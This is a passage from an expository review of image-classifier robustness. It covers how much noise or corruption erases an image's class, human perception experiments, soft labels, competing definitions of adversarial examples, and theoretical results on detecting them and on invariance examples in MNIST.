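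The accuracy approaches 50% as the noise grows but never reaches it, so no noise level erases the class completely. Requiring 90% accuracy would put the limit at σ ≈ 0.78, and requiring 75% would put it at σ ≈ 1.5. A similar small-steps argument to the one about brightness therefore applies to labels.

Real photographs contain many measurements that carry information about the class. If n of them each carry the same ±1 signal with independent noise of standard deviation σ, averaging them divides the noise by √n, and the best possible accuracy becomes Φ(√n/σ). With 100 measurements, noise of σ = 10 therefore lowers accuracy only as much as σ = 1 does with one measurement. This helps explain why a large photograph can stay recognizable under noise that would make a small one unrecognizable.

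Real photographs may lose their class more abruptly than this calculation suggests. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, studied this loss with a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. They added noise to ImageNet photographs for up to 1,000 steps, then had the model remove it. They didn't give the model the original's class, so the restored picture showed only what the noisy image might have been.

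With little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. At a certain noise level, the chance that the restored picture still showed the original class fell suddenly to nearly that of random guessing. To measure the change, Sclocchi and colleagues ran 10,000 photographs and their restored versions through a separate classifier. The similarity between their logits dropped sharply about halfway through the 1,000 steps, while the similarity in the classifier's early layers, which respond to simple local features, declined smoothly. Some details remained after the class changed. For example, a dog's paws and ears turned up on a jaguar, and a sofa's armrests took the shape of a car's headlights.

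Sclocchi and colleagues explain the drop with a mathematical model in which a class determines large parts, those parts determine smaller ones, and so on. As the number of levels grows, the loss of the class becomes a true jump, while the small parts still fade gradually.

This is the best candidate for a natural limit on corruption strength, at least for Gaussian noise. But it describes a typical photograph, and individual photographs could lose their class with less or more noise. It also depends on the diffusion model being close to the best possible observer. A better model might recover the class from noisier images, which would raise the limit.

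### What people can still recognize

Applying the perception rule requires showing corrupted images to people. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked 15 people recruited online to tell ten breeds of dog apart. The participants first studied example photographs and could look at them again during the test. They had no time limit and no "don't know" option. They averaged 92.9% on clean images, after Dodge and Karam removed one person who had scored 8%.

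Dodge and Karam tested people and three networks on photographs with five levels of blur or Gaussian noise. People did much better than the networks at high levels, even after the networks were fine-tuned on the same type of distortion. In preliminary tests, people still did well when the noise had a standard deviation of 100 on the 0–255 scale, so the experiment went up to 200.

The procedure probably overstated what people could recognize. Each photograph appeared first at its strongest distortion, and a correct answer also counted as correct for all weaker levels. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would have a 41% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, and so of getting credit at the mildest level. The networks went through the same procedure, so the comparison between people and networks is more reliable than the absolute accuracies. A follow-up, *Can the early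 human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), again found people ahead at the largest distortions, although fine-tuned networks came close to them at most other levels.

Geirhos and colleagues ran the test in a laboratory and collected 82,880 answers for twelve kinds of distortion, usually from five or six people per distortion. An image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing, and the viewer chose one of 16 broad classes, such as dog, chair or truck. People were more robust than ordinary networks to most distortions. Their mistakes also differed in kind. As the images got worse, people spread their answers fairly evenly over the classes, while one network classified nearly every very noisy image as a bottle.

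### A human-tolerated range

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used such experiments to set limits on corruption. Their principle is that a change to an image that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the machine's either. This is a purpose rule for safety-critical systems, with limits based on human perception.

They didn't measure a change by the program's settings, because the same brightening can reveal an object in a dark photograph and hide it in a bright one. Instead they used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which compares how much information a model of human vision can extract from the altered image and from the original. They define the visual change as

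Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

and set it to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. An untouched photograph has a Δᵥ of 0, and one that has lost all its visual information has a Δᵥ of 1. Unlike the severity levels of ImageNet-C, this scale takes the individual photograph into account.

Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 online participants images for 200 milliseconds at a time and asked whether each image showed a car. They tested eight transformations, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. Five people judged every image, and no one saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers then grouped the images by Δᵥ and looked for the point at which performance fell significantly, once for accuracy and once for consistency, meaning how often people gave the altered image the same answer as the original.

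| Transformation | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, same answer | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |

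People recognized cars in ImageNet photographs with added frost about as well as in the originals until Δᵥ reached 0.84. They evidently don't need most of the visual information in a large photograph to recognize what it shows. Three of the four accuracy limits are much lower for the tiny CIFAR-10 images, which makes sense if those images have less information to spare. The values are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. For brightness on ImageNet, for example, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86, but its table gives 0.87 for both.

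Hu and colleagues' limits mark where performance starts to fall, which happens before the class disappears. Just beyond the limit, most people may still see the car. With more participants, a smaller drop becomes statistically significant, so the limit moves down. Tests for distribution shift have the same weakness. Participants were only asked "car or not car", so the limits might be lower for telling a dog from a cat.

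VIF also measures the image as a whole, so frost over an empty sky and frost over the car can produce the same Δᵥ but affect recognition very differently.

### People and networks over the whole range

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the method to 14 corruptions, 16 classes and 7,718 participants, who gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images. They plotted accuracy against Δᵥ from 0 to 1, for people and for 21 networks, and compared the areas under the curves. Their two measures are

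HMRI = 1 − (area by which people lead) / (area under the human curve)

MRSI = (area by which the network leads) / (area under the network's curve)

The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) is 1 if the network is at least as accurate as people at every level of change. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) is above 0 if the network is more accurate than people at one or more levels.

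Suppose people are 90% accurate up to a Δᵥ of 0.8 and 40% accurate beyond it, while a network is 70% and 50% accurate over the same ranges. The area under the human curve is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.80, and people lead by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the first range, so HMRI is 1 − 0.16/0.80 = 0.80. The area under the network's curve is 0.66, and the network leads by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 in the second range, so MRSI is 0.02/0.66 ≈ 0.03. A single average would hide the network's lead on the most corrupted images.

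No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. A standard ResNet-50 had an HMRI of 0.64 for median blur, 0.57 for frosted-glass blur and 0.52 for frost. Fine-tuning on images from the full range of changes raised these figures to 0.83, 0.77 and 0.69. Current models are probably closer to human accuracy, since the strongest networks in the study date from 2023.

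Under Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people once Δᵥ exceeded 0.85. By then the noise has removed most of what people need for recognition, so the networks' correct answers are a problem for the perception rule. If viewers see no dog, a network that answers "dog" is wrong under that rule, even though it has correctly identified the original. On LAION-C, however, people beat every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines.

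The human curves fall slowly at first, then more steeply after a turning point. The turning point differs between corruptions, but people's curves were statistically indistinguishable among four kinds of noise and among five kinds of blur. Networks did respond differently to different kinds of noise, doing better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise at high levels. A single limit could therefore cover a whole family of corruptions if it were based on human perception, but not if it were based on a network's accuracy.

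### Why human panels don't settle the matter

All of these results depend on how people saw the images. A 200-millisecond glimpse allows a fair comparison with a network that processes each image in a single pass, but it is a poor test of whether a picture still shows a dog, because someone who studies it for ten seconds might notice an ear. In Dodge and Karam's experiment, the median time for a clean image was about 6 seconds.

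Forcing people to choose from a list creates another problem, because they can't report that they see nothing. If a share r of viewers recognize the object and the rest guess evenly among k classes, the accuracy is

a = r + (1 − r)/k

An accuracy of 60% then means that 57% of viewers recognized the object if there were 16 classes, but only 20% if there were two. In the car experiment, viewers would be right 50% of the time on average even if the photograph were completely black.

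What a viewer can recognise also depends on expertise. Someone who has never heard of a basenji can't identify one in a photograph, corrupted or not, and a radiologist may find a tumour where other people see a grey smear. But ordinary viewers aren't always worse. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), three experts estimated the probability that sampled objects belonged to a given class, and their estimates matched the votes of online workers well. On average, the experts gave 0.75 to 0.85 for clear cases and 0.4 to 0.5 for ambiguous ones. The experiment compared averages, so experts and workers may have disagreed about individual objects.

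People also disagree with the official labels of some uncorrupted images. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for 150 of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, no annotator thought the labelled object was in the picture. An experiment on corrupted images should therefore also test the originals, as Hu and colleagues did. Otherwise it will count some existing labelling errors as damage from the corruption.

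### Soft labels

Researchers can give an image a soft label, which records how people's opinions about its class are divided, rather than a single class. For example, a soft label might be 70% dog, 20% cat and 10% no recognizable class. As a photograph gets brighter, the share for "dog" can fall gradually, so researchers don't have to choose a brightness at which the label "dog" stops applying.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected such labels for digits from 480 people. For each image, participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. Answering "no" to all ten put the image in a non-digit class, so participants were not forced to choose a digit. In one version of the soft label, "yes" has a weight of 1 and "unsure" 0.5. Each participant's weights are scaled to add up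 to one, then averaged with everyone else's.

Suppose six people look at a smudged digit. Three accept only 5, one accepts only 8, one rejects every digit, and one accepts 5 but is unsure about 8. The last person's vote counts as two thirds for 5 and one third for 8. The soft label is then 61% for 5, 22% for 8 and 17% for "not a digit".

Pavlovic and colleagues compared a sample of ordinary MNIST digits with digits that a generative network had made by blending two others. A network had also labeled the blends. People agreed unanimously on 60% of the MNIST digits but only 19% of the blends. Their majority choice differed from the existing label for about 3% of the MNIST digits and 33% of the blends. A network's uncertainty is therefore an unreliable guide to what people see in an ambiguous image.

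Soft labels also have limits. With about six people per image, as in this study, the standard error of an evenly split vote is around 20 percentage points. A 50% share can mean that half the viewers clearly see a dog or that all of them are half sure. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer still has to choose a cut-off, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

### Votes by networks on corrupted images

Collecting human votes for every corruption and strength is expensive, while labeling the images with networks costs almost nothing. Islam and colleagues used four networks to label CIFAR-10 images altered by 15 corruptions at three severities, and averaged the networks' softmax probabilities into a soft label for each image. The networks' labels differed from the original ones between 8.3% and 75.0% of the time, depending on the corruption.

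Islam and colleagues define a corruption as a change that preserves the meaning of the image, but some of their examples suggest otherwise. In one photograph, lower contrast hides a dog's fur, snout and ears, leaving a dark silhouette that resembles a black cat. The label "cat" is an error under the source rule but may be correct under the perception rule.

They also tried keeping only images that all four networks had labelled correctly before the corruption. For light frost, the error rate fell from 10.1% to 2.8%, so most of those errors had little to do with frost. For frosted-glass blur at severity 3, it fell only from 64.6% to 61.8%, so the blur had caused nearly all of the errors.

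The networks' new labels often converged on a few classes. With Gaussian noise at severity 3, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label came from frog photographs. The many planes and ships among the rest are unlikely to have come to look like frogs. The networks probably share a tendency to label speckled textures "frog", much as the network in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment labelled them "bottle". Agreement among networks is therefore weak evidence that a picture has changed class.

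Islam and colleagues argue that some wrong labels fit the corrupted images. They point to Co-Teaching, a training method that treats hard-to-learn labels as likely errors. It reached 65.8% accuracy on an older set of labels, about 48% of which were wrong, but only 44.7% on the images with Gaussian noise, apparently because the wrong labels were easy to learn. However, its accuracy was about the same, 44.9%, when it trained on the clean photographs with the same wrong labels. The concentration of errors in a few classes explains both results, while a change in what the pictures show would explain only the result on the noisy images.

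Islam and colleagues compared the networks' votes with CIFAR10-H, a set of human soft labels for CIFAR-10. The votes were closest to the human labels for mild weather effects and mild digital corruptions, and further away for severe noise and blur. But people gave the CIFAR10-H labels after seeing the uncorrupted photographs, and Islam and colleagues warn against treating those labels as correct for severely corrupted ones. To find out whether people still see a dog in Guérin and colleagues' brightest photograph, researchers would have to show them that photograph, give them enough time to look, and let them answer "nothing".

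## Whether adversarial images are out of distribution

Guérin and colleagues ask whether changing random pixels counts as an adversarial attack if it produces a few extra misclassifications. The answer depends on the definition of an adversarial image, which researchers have based on the maker's intent, on how far the image differs from an ordinary one, and on how the classifier responds to it.

### Intent, size and effect

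Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples", wrote in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the term had no standard definition. He preferred to define adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. Under this definition, an adversarial image doesn't have to be a slightly altered copy of another image. Goodfellow's example is a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, taken to confuse a classifier, which tagged it only as "material". The image doesn't have to fool the model either, because if only successful attempts counted, every classifier's error rate on adversarial images would be 100% by definition. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) adopts the same definition and adds that the image doesn't need any other special property.

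Defining adversarial images by the size of the change goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, who used the term "adversarial examples" for slightly altered photographs. Nobody has labelled the altered images, so researchers copy each label from the original. A size limit helps keep the copied labels correct, because a large change could alter the image's class. Goodfellow therefore wanted ε, the size limit, to be as large as possible without changing the class.

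Whether a change counts as small depends on how one measures it. Goodfellow randomly changed every pixel of a handwritten 4 by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. By straight-line distance, the noisy 4 was 4.8 from the original, while another 4 in the collection was only 2.83 from a 9. By the largest change to any single pixel, the noisy 4 was only 0.3 from the original, while every 4 in the collection was at least 0.76 from every 9.

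*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines adversarial images by their effect. Its glossary describes them as modified test images that make a model misclassify or misbehave, and does not mention intent.

Many papers combine these criteria. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) collected published definitions, some of which require malice and some of which require a change people can't detect. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) combines size and effect by counting any mislabelled image within the perturbation bound as adversarial. The table applies each criterion separately.

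| Image | Intent | Size | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise within the bound, mislabelled | No | Yes | Yes |
| Camera noise within the bound, labelled correctly | No | Yes | No |
| Computed change within the bound, labelled correctly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stop sign with an attacker's stickers, mislabelled | Yes | No | Yes |

Whether the random-pixel images of Guérin and colleagues are adversarial depends on whether the term is defined by intent, size or effect. If it is defined by intent, an image is adversarial when somebody changed its pixels to cause errors, but not when a faulty sensor produced an identical file. If it is defined by size, turning ten pixels white is a small change measured by the number of pixels changed, but a large one measured by the biggest change to any pixel. If it is defined by effect, only the few images that the classifier gets wrong after the change are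 adversarial.

It seems simplest to call a random change to an image a corruption, because nobody used the classifier to choose the pixels. If somebody makes many random versions and keeps only those the classifier gets wrong, the choice depends on the classifier, and the result is a crude attack.

Random changes also do much less damage than changes found by searching. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. When every pixel value was changed at random by up to 0.03, about 8 of 255 levels, the network kept 97.6% of its correct labels on average. With changes of up to 0.08, it kept 76.2%. Attacks that searched for the most harmful change left it with no correct labels.

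### The arguments for "in" and "out"

The argument that adversarial images are in distribution has two premises: people can't tell them from ordinary photographs, and images people can't tell apart come from the same distribution.

People usually can't see the smallest adversarial perturbations, although they can see stickers on a stop sign. They may still react to changes that look harmless. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that small changes designed to fool networks also misled people who saw the images only briefly.

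The other premise is weaker, because it leads to the same small-steps paradox as brightness does and there is direct evidence against it. *PixelDefend* (2017) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 and compared the likelihoods it gave to clean and attacked images. The likelihoods differed considerably, although the model had no information about the attacks or the classifier under attack. This means the attacks left a statistical trace in the images that people don't notice.

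The argument for treating adversarial images as OOD is that attackers search for them instead of sampling them. Goodfellow points out that this breaks both parts of the usual assumption that images are independent and identically distributed, because an attacker can choose unusual images and submit a successful one repeatedly.

This is a good reason to treat the attacker as a different source, but it doesn't show that each image is unusual, because a search can return an ordinary photograph. The ResNet-34 in the brightness experiment mislabelled about 630 of the 10,000 original test images. An attacker could submit only those 630, and each would still be an unaltered image from the ID test set. To conclude that an adversarial image is itself OOD, we also have to assume that the search leads to regions of image space where natural images don't occur.

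### On and off the manifold

If somebody turns a cup all the way around in front of a camera, the pictures trace a closed curve through the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-sized images. Changing the light and the distance adds more dimensions, but far fewer than 3,072. Many researchers assume that all natural images lie on or near such a surface, called the data manifold. They call an adversarial image on-manifold if it lies on that surface and off-manifold otherwise.

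Between 2017 and 2022, several teams tested whether adversarial images are always off the manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) approximated the surface around CIFAR-10 photographs and restricted an attack to changes either along it or away from it. The off-manifold images were much closer to the originals than the on-manifold ones, and only slightly further away than images from an unrestricted attack. The off-manifold changes looked like faint noise, while the on-manifold attack turned a plane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings, so "plane" may no longer have been the right label. These results suggest that an unrestricted attack mostly leaves the manifold, because a smaller change in that direction is enough to cause an error.

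An adversarial attack can succeed without leaving the data manifold. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) used artificial data whose classes are spheres of different sizes, so the manifold was known exactly. The attack searched only along the sphere where it started, so every point it tried stayed in the same class and in the support of the data. It still found points that the network misclassified.

Nobody knows the manifold of photographs, so tests on real images rely on approximations. Using these, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones, even against networks that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked images). This doesn't contradict the dimpled-manifold result, which concerned distances rather than success rates.

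The evidence from likelihoods is also mixed. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) confirmed that typical adversarial images have low likelihood under a generative model. But an attacker who knew that model could find misclassified images with higher likelihoods than the originals. Likelihood is also a doubtful measure of whether an image is ID, as the house-number results showed.

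The off-manifold premise therefore holds for many common attacks but not for all adversarial images. Vassilev and colleagues write that adversarial examples may come from the training distribution or be out of distribution.

### The same errors that noise finds

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, questioned whether adversarial images are a separate kind of image at all. They considered the error set, which contains every image that a classifier gets wrong. Suppose the boundary of this set is flat near a given photograph, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value causes an error in a fraction μ of cases. The distance from the photograph to the nearest error is then

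d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share μ of the curve below it. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this point is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-sized image is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 away. An occasional error under noise therefore implies that another error lies about 24 times closer to the photograph. Random noise practically never finds it, because noise spreads its change over thousands of directions that don't matter.

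Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but for most test images the formula roughly matched the distances an attack found. For a photograph of a panda, it predicted that a particular error would be 0.25 away. A search found that error at 0.19, while typical noisy versions of the photograph were about 31 away. Another search found a different wrong label only 0.024 away, so the formula is a rough guide. Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through image space, where the errors from random noise and from the search belonged to one connected region. In the slice they discuss, the adversarial image stood out only because it was close to the clean photograph.

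On this view, attacks and noise are different ways of finding the same errors. A boundary between noisy and adversarial images would have to depend on how someone found them, which brings back the definition by intent.

### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them

If adversarial images were OOD, a system might be able to reject them with a detector instead of labeling them correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that building a robust detector is nearly as hard as building a robust classifier.

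In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. Take a photograph of a dog and a perturbation bound ε of 8 levels per pixel value. The detector is robust for this photograph if it labels the original "dog" and, for every version within 8 levels, either gives the label "dog" or rejects the image. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, use its label.
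2. If it rejects the image, search everything within 4 levels of that image for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that one.

Suppose an attacker has changed the dog photograph by at most 4 levels. The search in step 2 will succeed, because the original photograph is within range and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different image first, that image is within 4 levels of the altered one, and so at most 8 levels from the original. Within that distance, the only label the detector gives is "dog". The new classifier therefore labels the photograph correctly after any change of up to 4 levels, or ε/2.

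The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The argument also works for any measure of distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Over a set of images, the classifier's error rate under attack at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε.

Step 2 may take impossibly long, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. Tramèr argues that the theorem is still informative because the construction needs no extra data, and a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can make a network robust on 100% of the training images, but the network does much worse on new ones. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows for certain whether unlimited computing power would help.

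Tramèr also proved a converse: a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector also rejects some ordinary photographs, so its accuracy on unaltered images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims about 14 detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known in 2021. One CIFAR-10 detector supposedly handled 75% of images under attacks of size 2.9, measured by straight-line distance. That would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks of size 1.45, but the best known classifier had 30% accuracy at that size. The developers had mostly tested their detectors on a fixed collection of attacks, not on attacks designed to get past them, and other researchers later broke several of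 the detectors.

Defences with a mathematical guarantee fit the theorem much better. One classifier had a guaranteed 39% accuracy for changes of up to 4 levels, and one detector had a guaranteed 37% for changes of up to 8 levels.

If computing power isn't a limit, letting a system reject images roughly doubles the size of the attacks it can withstand, and any larger gain requires better robust classification. Vassilev and colleagues describe detection and robust classification as equivalent, which leaves out both the factor of two and the computation the search requires. The training distribution doesn't appear in the proof. Calling adversarial images OOD therefore doesn't make them easier to detect, and a detector that rejects a stored set of them may still accept a new one.

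The theorem doesn't cover stickers, because the usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, breaks the rule about detours. The theorem also concerns only the worst case. Detecting frogs or heavy blur can be much easier, because nobody is choosing those images to fool the detector.

### Confident labels for images that look like nothing

The attacks above start from a photograph. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images to which a network confidently assigns a class, whether or not they resemble a photograph. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class c:

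{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here p(c | x) is the softmax probability of class c given x, which can be any image. Drawing one sample from the set means starting with random noise and adjusting the pixel values until p(c | x) passes 0.9.

They measured the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their main directions of variation:

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

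The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 3,072 if it is spread equally over 3,072 directions. The other method compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second-nearest. These two distances become more similar as the dimension rises. The method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so its figures for networks are lower bounds.

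| CIFAR-10 images of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

For a standard ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similar results, and its participation ratio was as high for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

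Salvatore and colleagues argue that these huge regions explain adversarial images. If the region for "cat" extends in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog is close to it. In a simplified model, they replaced the region with an ellipsoid in a 3,072-dimensional space. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid was about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions and about 50 when it had all 3,072. The average squared distance between two random images is 512.

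They then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in robust accuracy, the share of test images a network still labels correctly under strong attacks of up to 8 levels. As predicted, more robust networks had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and random images lay further from those manifolds. Nobody had trained the networks to have low-dimensional manifolds. Nearly all the samples still looked like noise, and the exceptions came from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer, for classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

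The experiments show that almost any random starting point has noise images close to it that a standard network labels confidently. A label oracle would assign most of these images no class, and almost any definition of "out of distribution" that applies to any images at all would apply to them. Yet a monitor that accepts every image with a softmax share above 0.9 would accept them all.

The search started from random noise, which itself has a participation ratio near 3,072. For standard networks, the search hardly had to move, so the samples kept most of the noise's variation. Their ratio of 3,060 therefore shows that the region comes close to random images everywhere, but not how the region as a whole is shaped. In a strict sense, every network's region has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change to any pixel value leaves the share above 0.9. The 0.9 threshold also affects the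 comparison between networks. Robust networks typically give a share of only 60–70% to the test photographs they label correctly, so their perceptual manifolds leave out many ordinary photographs.

Dimension and robustness are correlated across 18 networks, but adversarial training may change both. The results also don't show whether a slightly altered photograph of a panda is out of distribution, since it can lie inside the network's region for "gibbon" and still be almost identical to a natural photograph.

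## Small perturbations that change what people see

When researchers attack a photograph of a dog, they usually keep the label "dog" for every altered version within the perturbation bound. Robust accuracy depends on this convention. It is uncontroversial for the panda, where each pixel value moved by 0.007. But a common bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, and some researchers have used much larger ones. Attacks within such bounds can sometimes change the class that people see.

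### Sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two ways a classifier f can fail within the bound. Both involve an image x that f labels correctly and an altered version x* at most ε away.

- In a sensitivity example, f(x*) ≠ f(x). The classifier changes its label, and researchers assume that the true class is still the same.
- In an invariance example, f(x*) = f(x), but 𝒪(x*) ≠ 𝒪(x) and 𝒪(x*) ≠ ⊥. The label oracle now assigns another class, and the classifier keeps the old label.

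Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. A classifier that still labels the image a 3 would pass an ordinary robustness test, although people would call that label wrong.

Whether the assumption behind sensitivity examples holds for an image x of class y depends on the size of the smallest change that gives it another class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : 𝒪(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

If ε is smaller than ε*(x), no change within the bound can turn the image into another class. If ε is larger, a classifier that gives the same label to every image within the bound must be wrong about at least one. The formula excludes changes that destroy the object without putting another in its place, because the oracle's answer is then ⊥. Even a bound below ε*(x) can therefore include images for which the original label makes no sense, such as a grey smear made from a picture of a dog, and a test of robust accuracy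 would still count only "dog" as correct.

A single bound also has to work for images with very different values of ε*(x). Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch and a version with a pineapple in place of the bird. The straight-line distance between the two is 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A network robust to every change of size 19 would have to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. A bound small enough to exclude the pineapple would also exclude noise that people can't see. This problem arises in any image collection with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

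### Why a better distance is hard to find

One response to the goldfinch example is to replace straight-line distance with a measure that tracks what people see. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "aligned with the oracle" if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

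Given an aligned distance for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a classifier could store one example of each class and give any new image the label of the nearest stored example. A new image of a dog would by definition be nearest to the stored dog, because that is the only stored example of its class. The classifier would need only ten labelled examples and would never make a mistake on images of the ten classes.

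Conversely, one can use a perfect classifier to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images with the same label and 1 otherwise. But this distance doesn't measure how much an image has changed.

The lemma shows that there is no easy way to get a perfect distance, but it defines "perfect" more strictly than a robustness test needs. Under its definition, any two photographs of dogs must be closer to each other than either is to any photograph of a cat. A tester only needs to know whether the class changes near one particular photograph, and an imperfect distance might be good enough to tell that correctly most of the time.

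### Digits that people relabelled

Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits within a bound and showed them to 40 people to find out how often the class changed. For each of 100 test digits, a program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of other classes to find a close match. It then moved each pixel value of the test digit towards the match by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the bound.

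Each person labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The table shows how often at least 70% of people chose the same new class.

| Digits | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered by the program | 21% | 37% |
| Altered by hand | 26% | 88% |

People didn't relabel any of the unaltered digits. In a separate attack that limited the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change, the program succeeded on 55% of digits, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average in the successful versions. The high rate for digits altered by hand at 0.4 shows that the program missed many possible changes, so its rates understate how often there exists a version that changes the digit's class.

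These results undermine a guarantee, proved by another team, that its network would give the original label to at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program altered at this bound, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's label stays the same, and keeping the label is a mistake when the change has turned a 3 into a 5.

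Robust networks did worse than an undefended one on these digits. At ε = 0.3, the undefended network gave the new label for 33% of the altered digits that people relabelled. A network adversarially trained at that bound never did, although it kept the original label for 92% of digits under a conventional attack of the same size. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at a range of bounds, those trained at larger bounds matched people's labels less often. Even networks trained at bounds below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance examples than the undefended one.

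A network can ignore changes that people consider decisive and still be accurate on ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain how with an invented task, simplified here. Each image has two numbers. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class. The second is +1 or −1, and in the collected data it nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second number is almost always right, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first number can change the true class, and the classifier's answer stays the same.

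The number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is probably a weak clue to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it works fairly well in MNIST, even when pixel values change by 0.4. The makers of the dataset centred and straightened the digits, which removed much of the variety in real handwriting. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large version of MNIST might not contain their altered digits. If so, a digit can have a clear class and lie within ε of a test image, yet never occur in the training distribution.

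The bounds in this experiment were about ten times the usual 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because, in 2020, it was the only image task on which networks had become robust to large changes. They cite earlier work on photographs that used smaller changes, though still at least twice the usual bound. A change of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and one of 16/255 could make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain.

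### Invalid images at the usual bound

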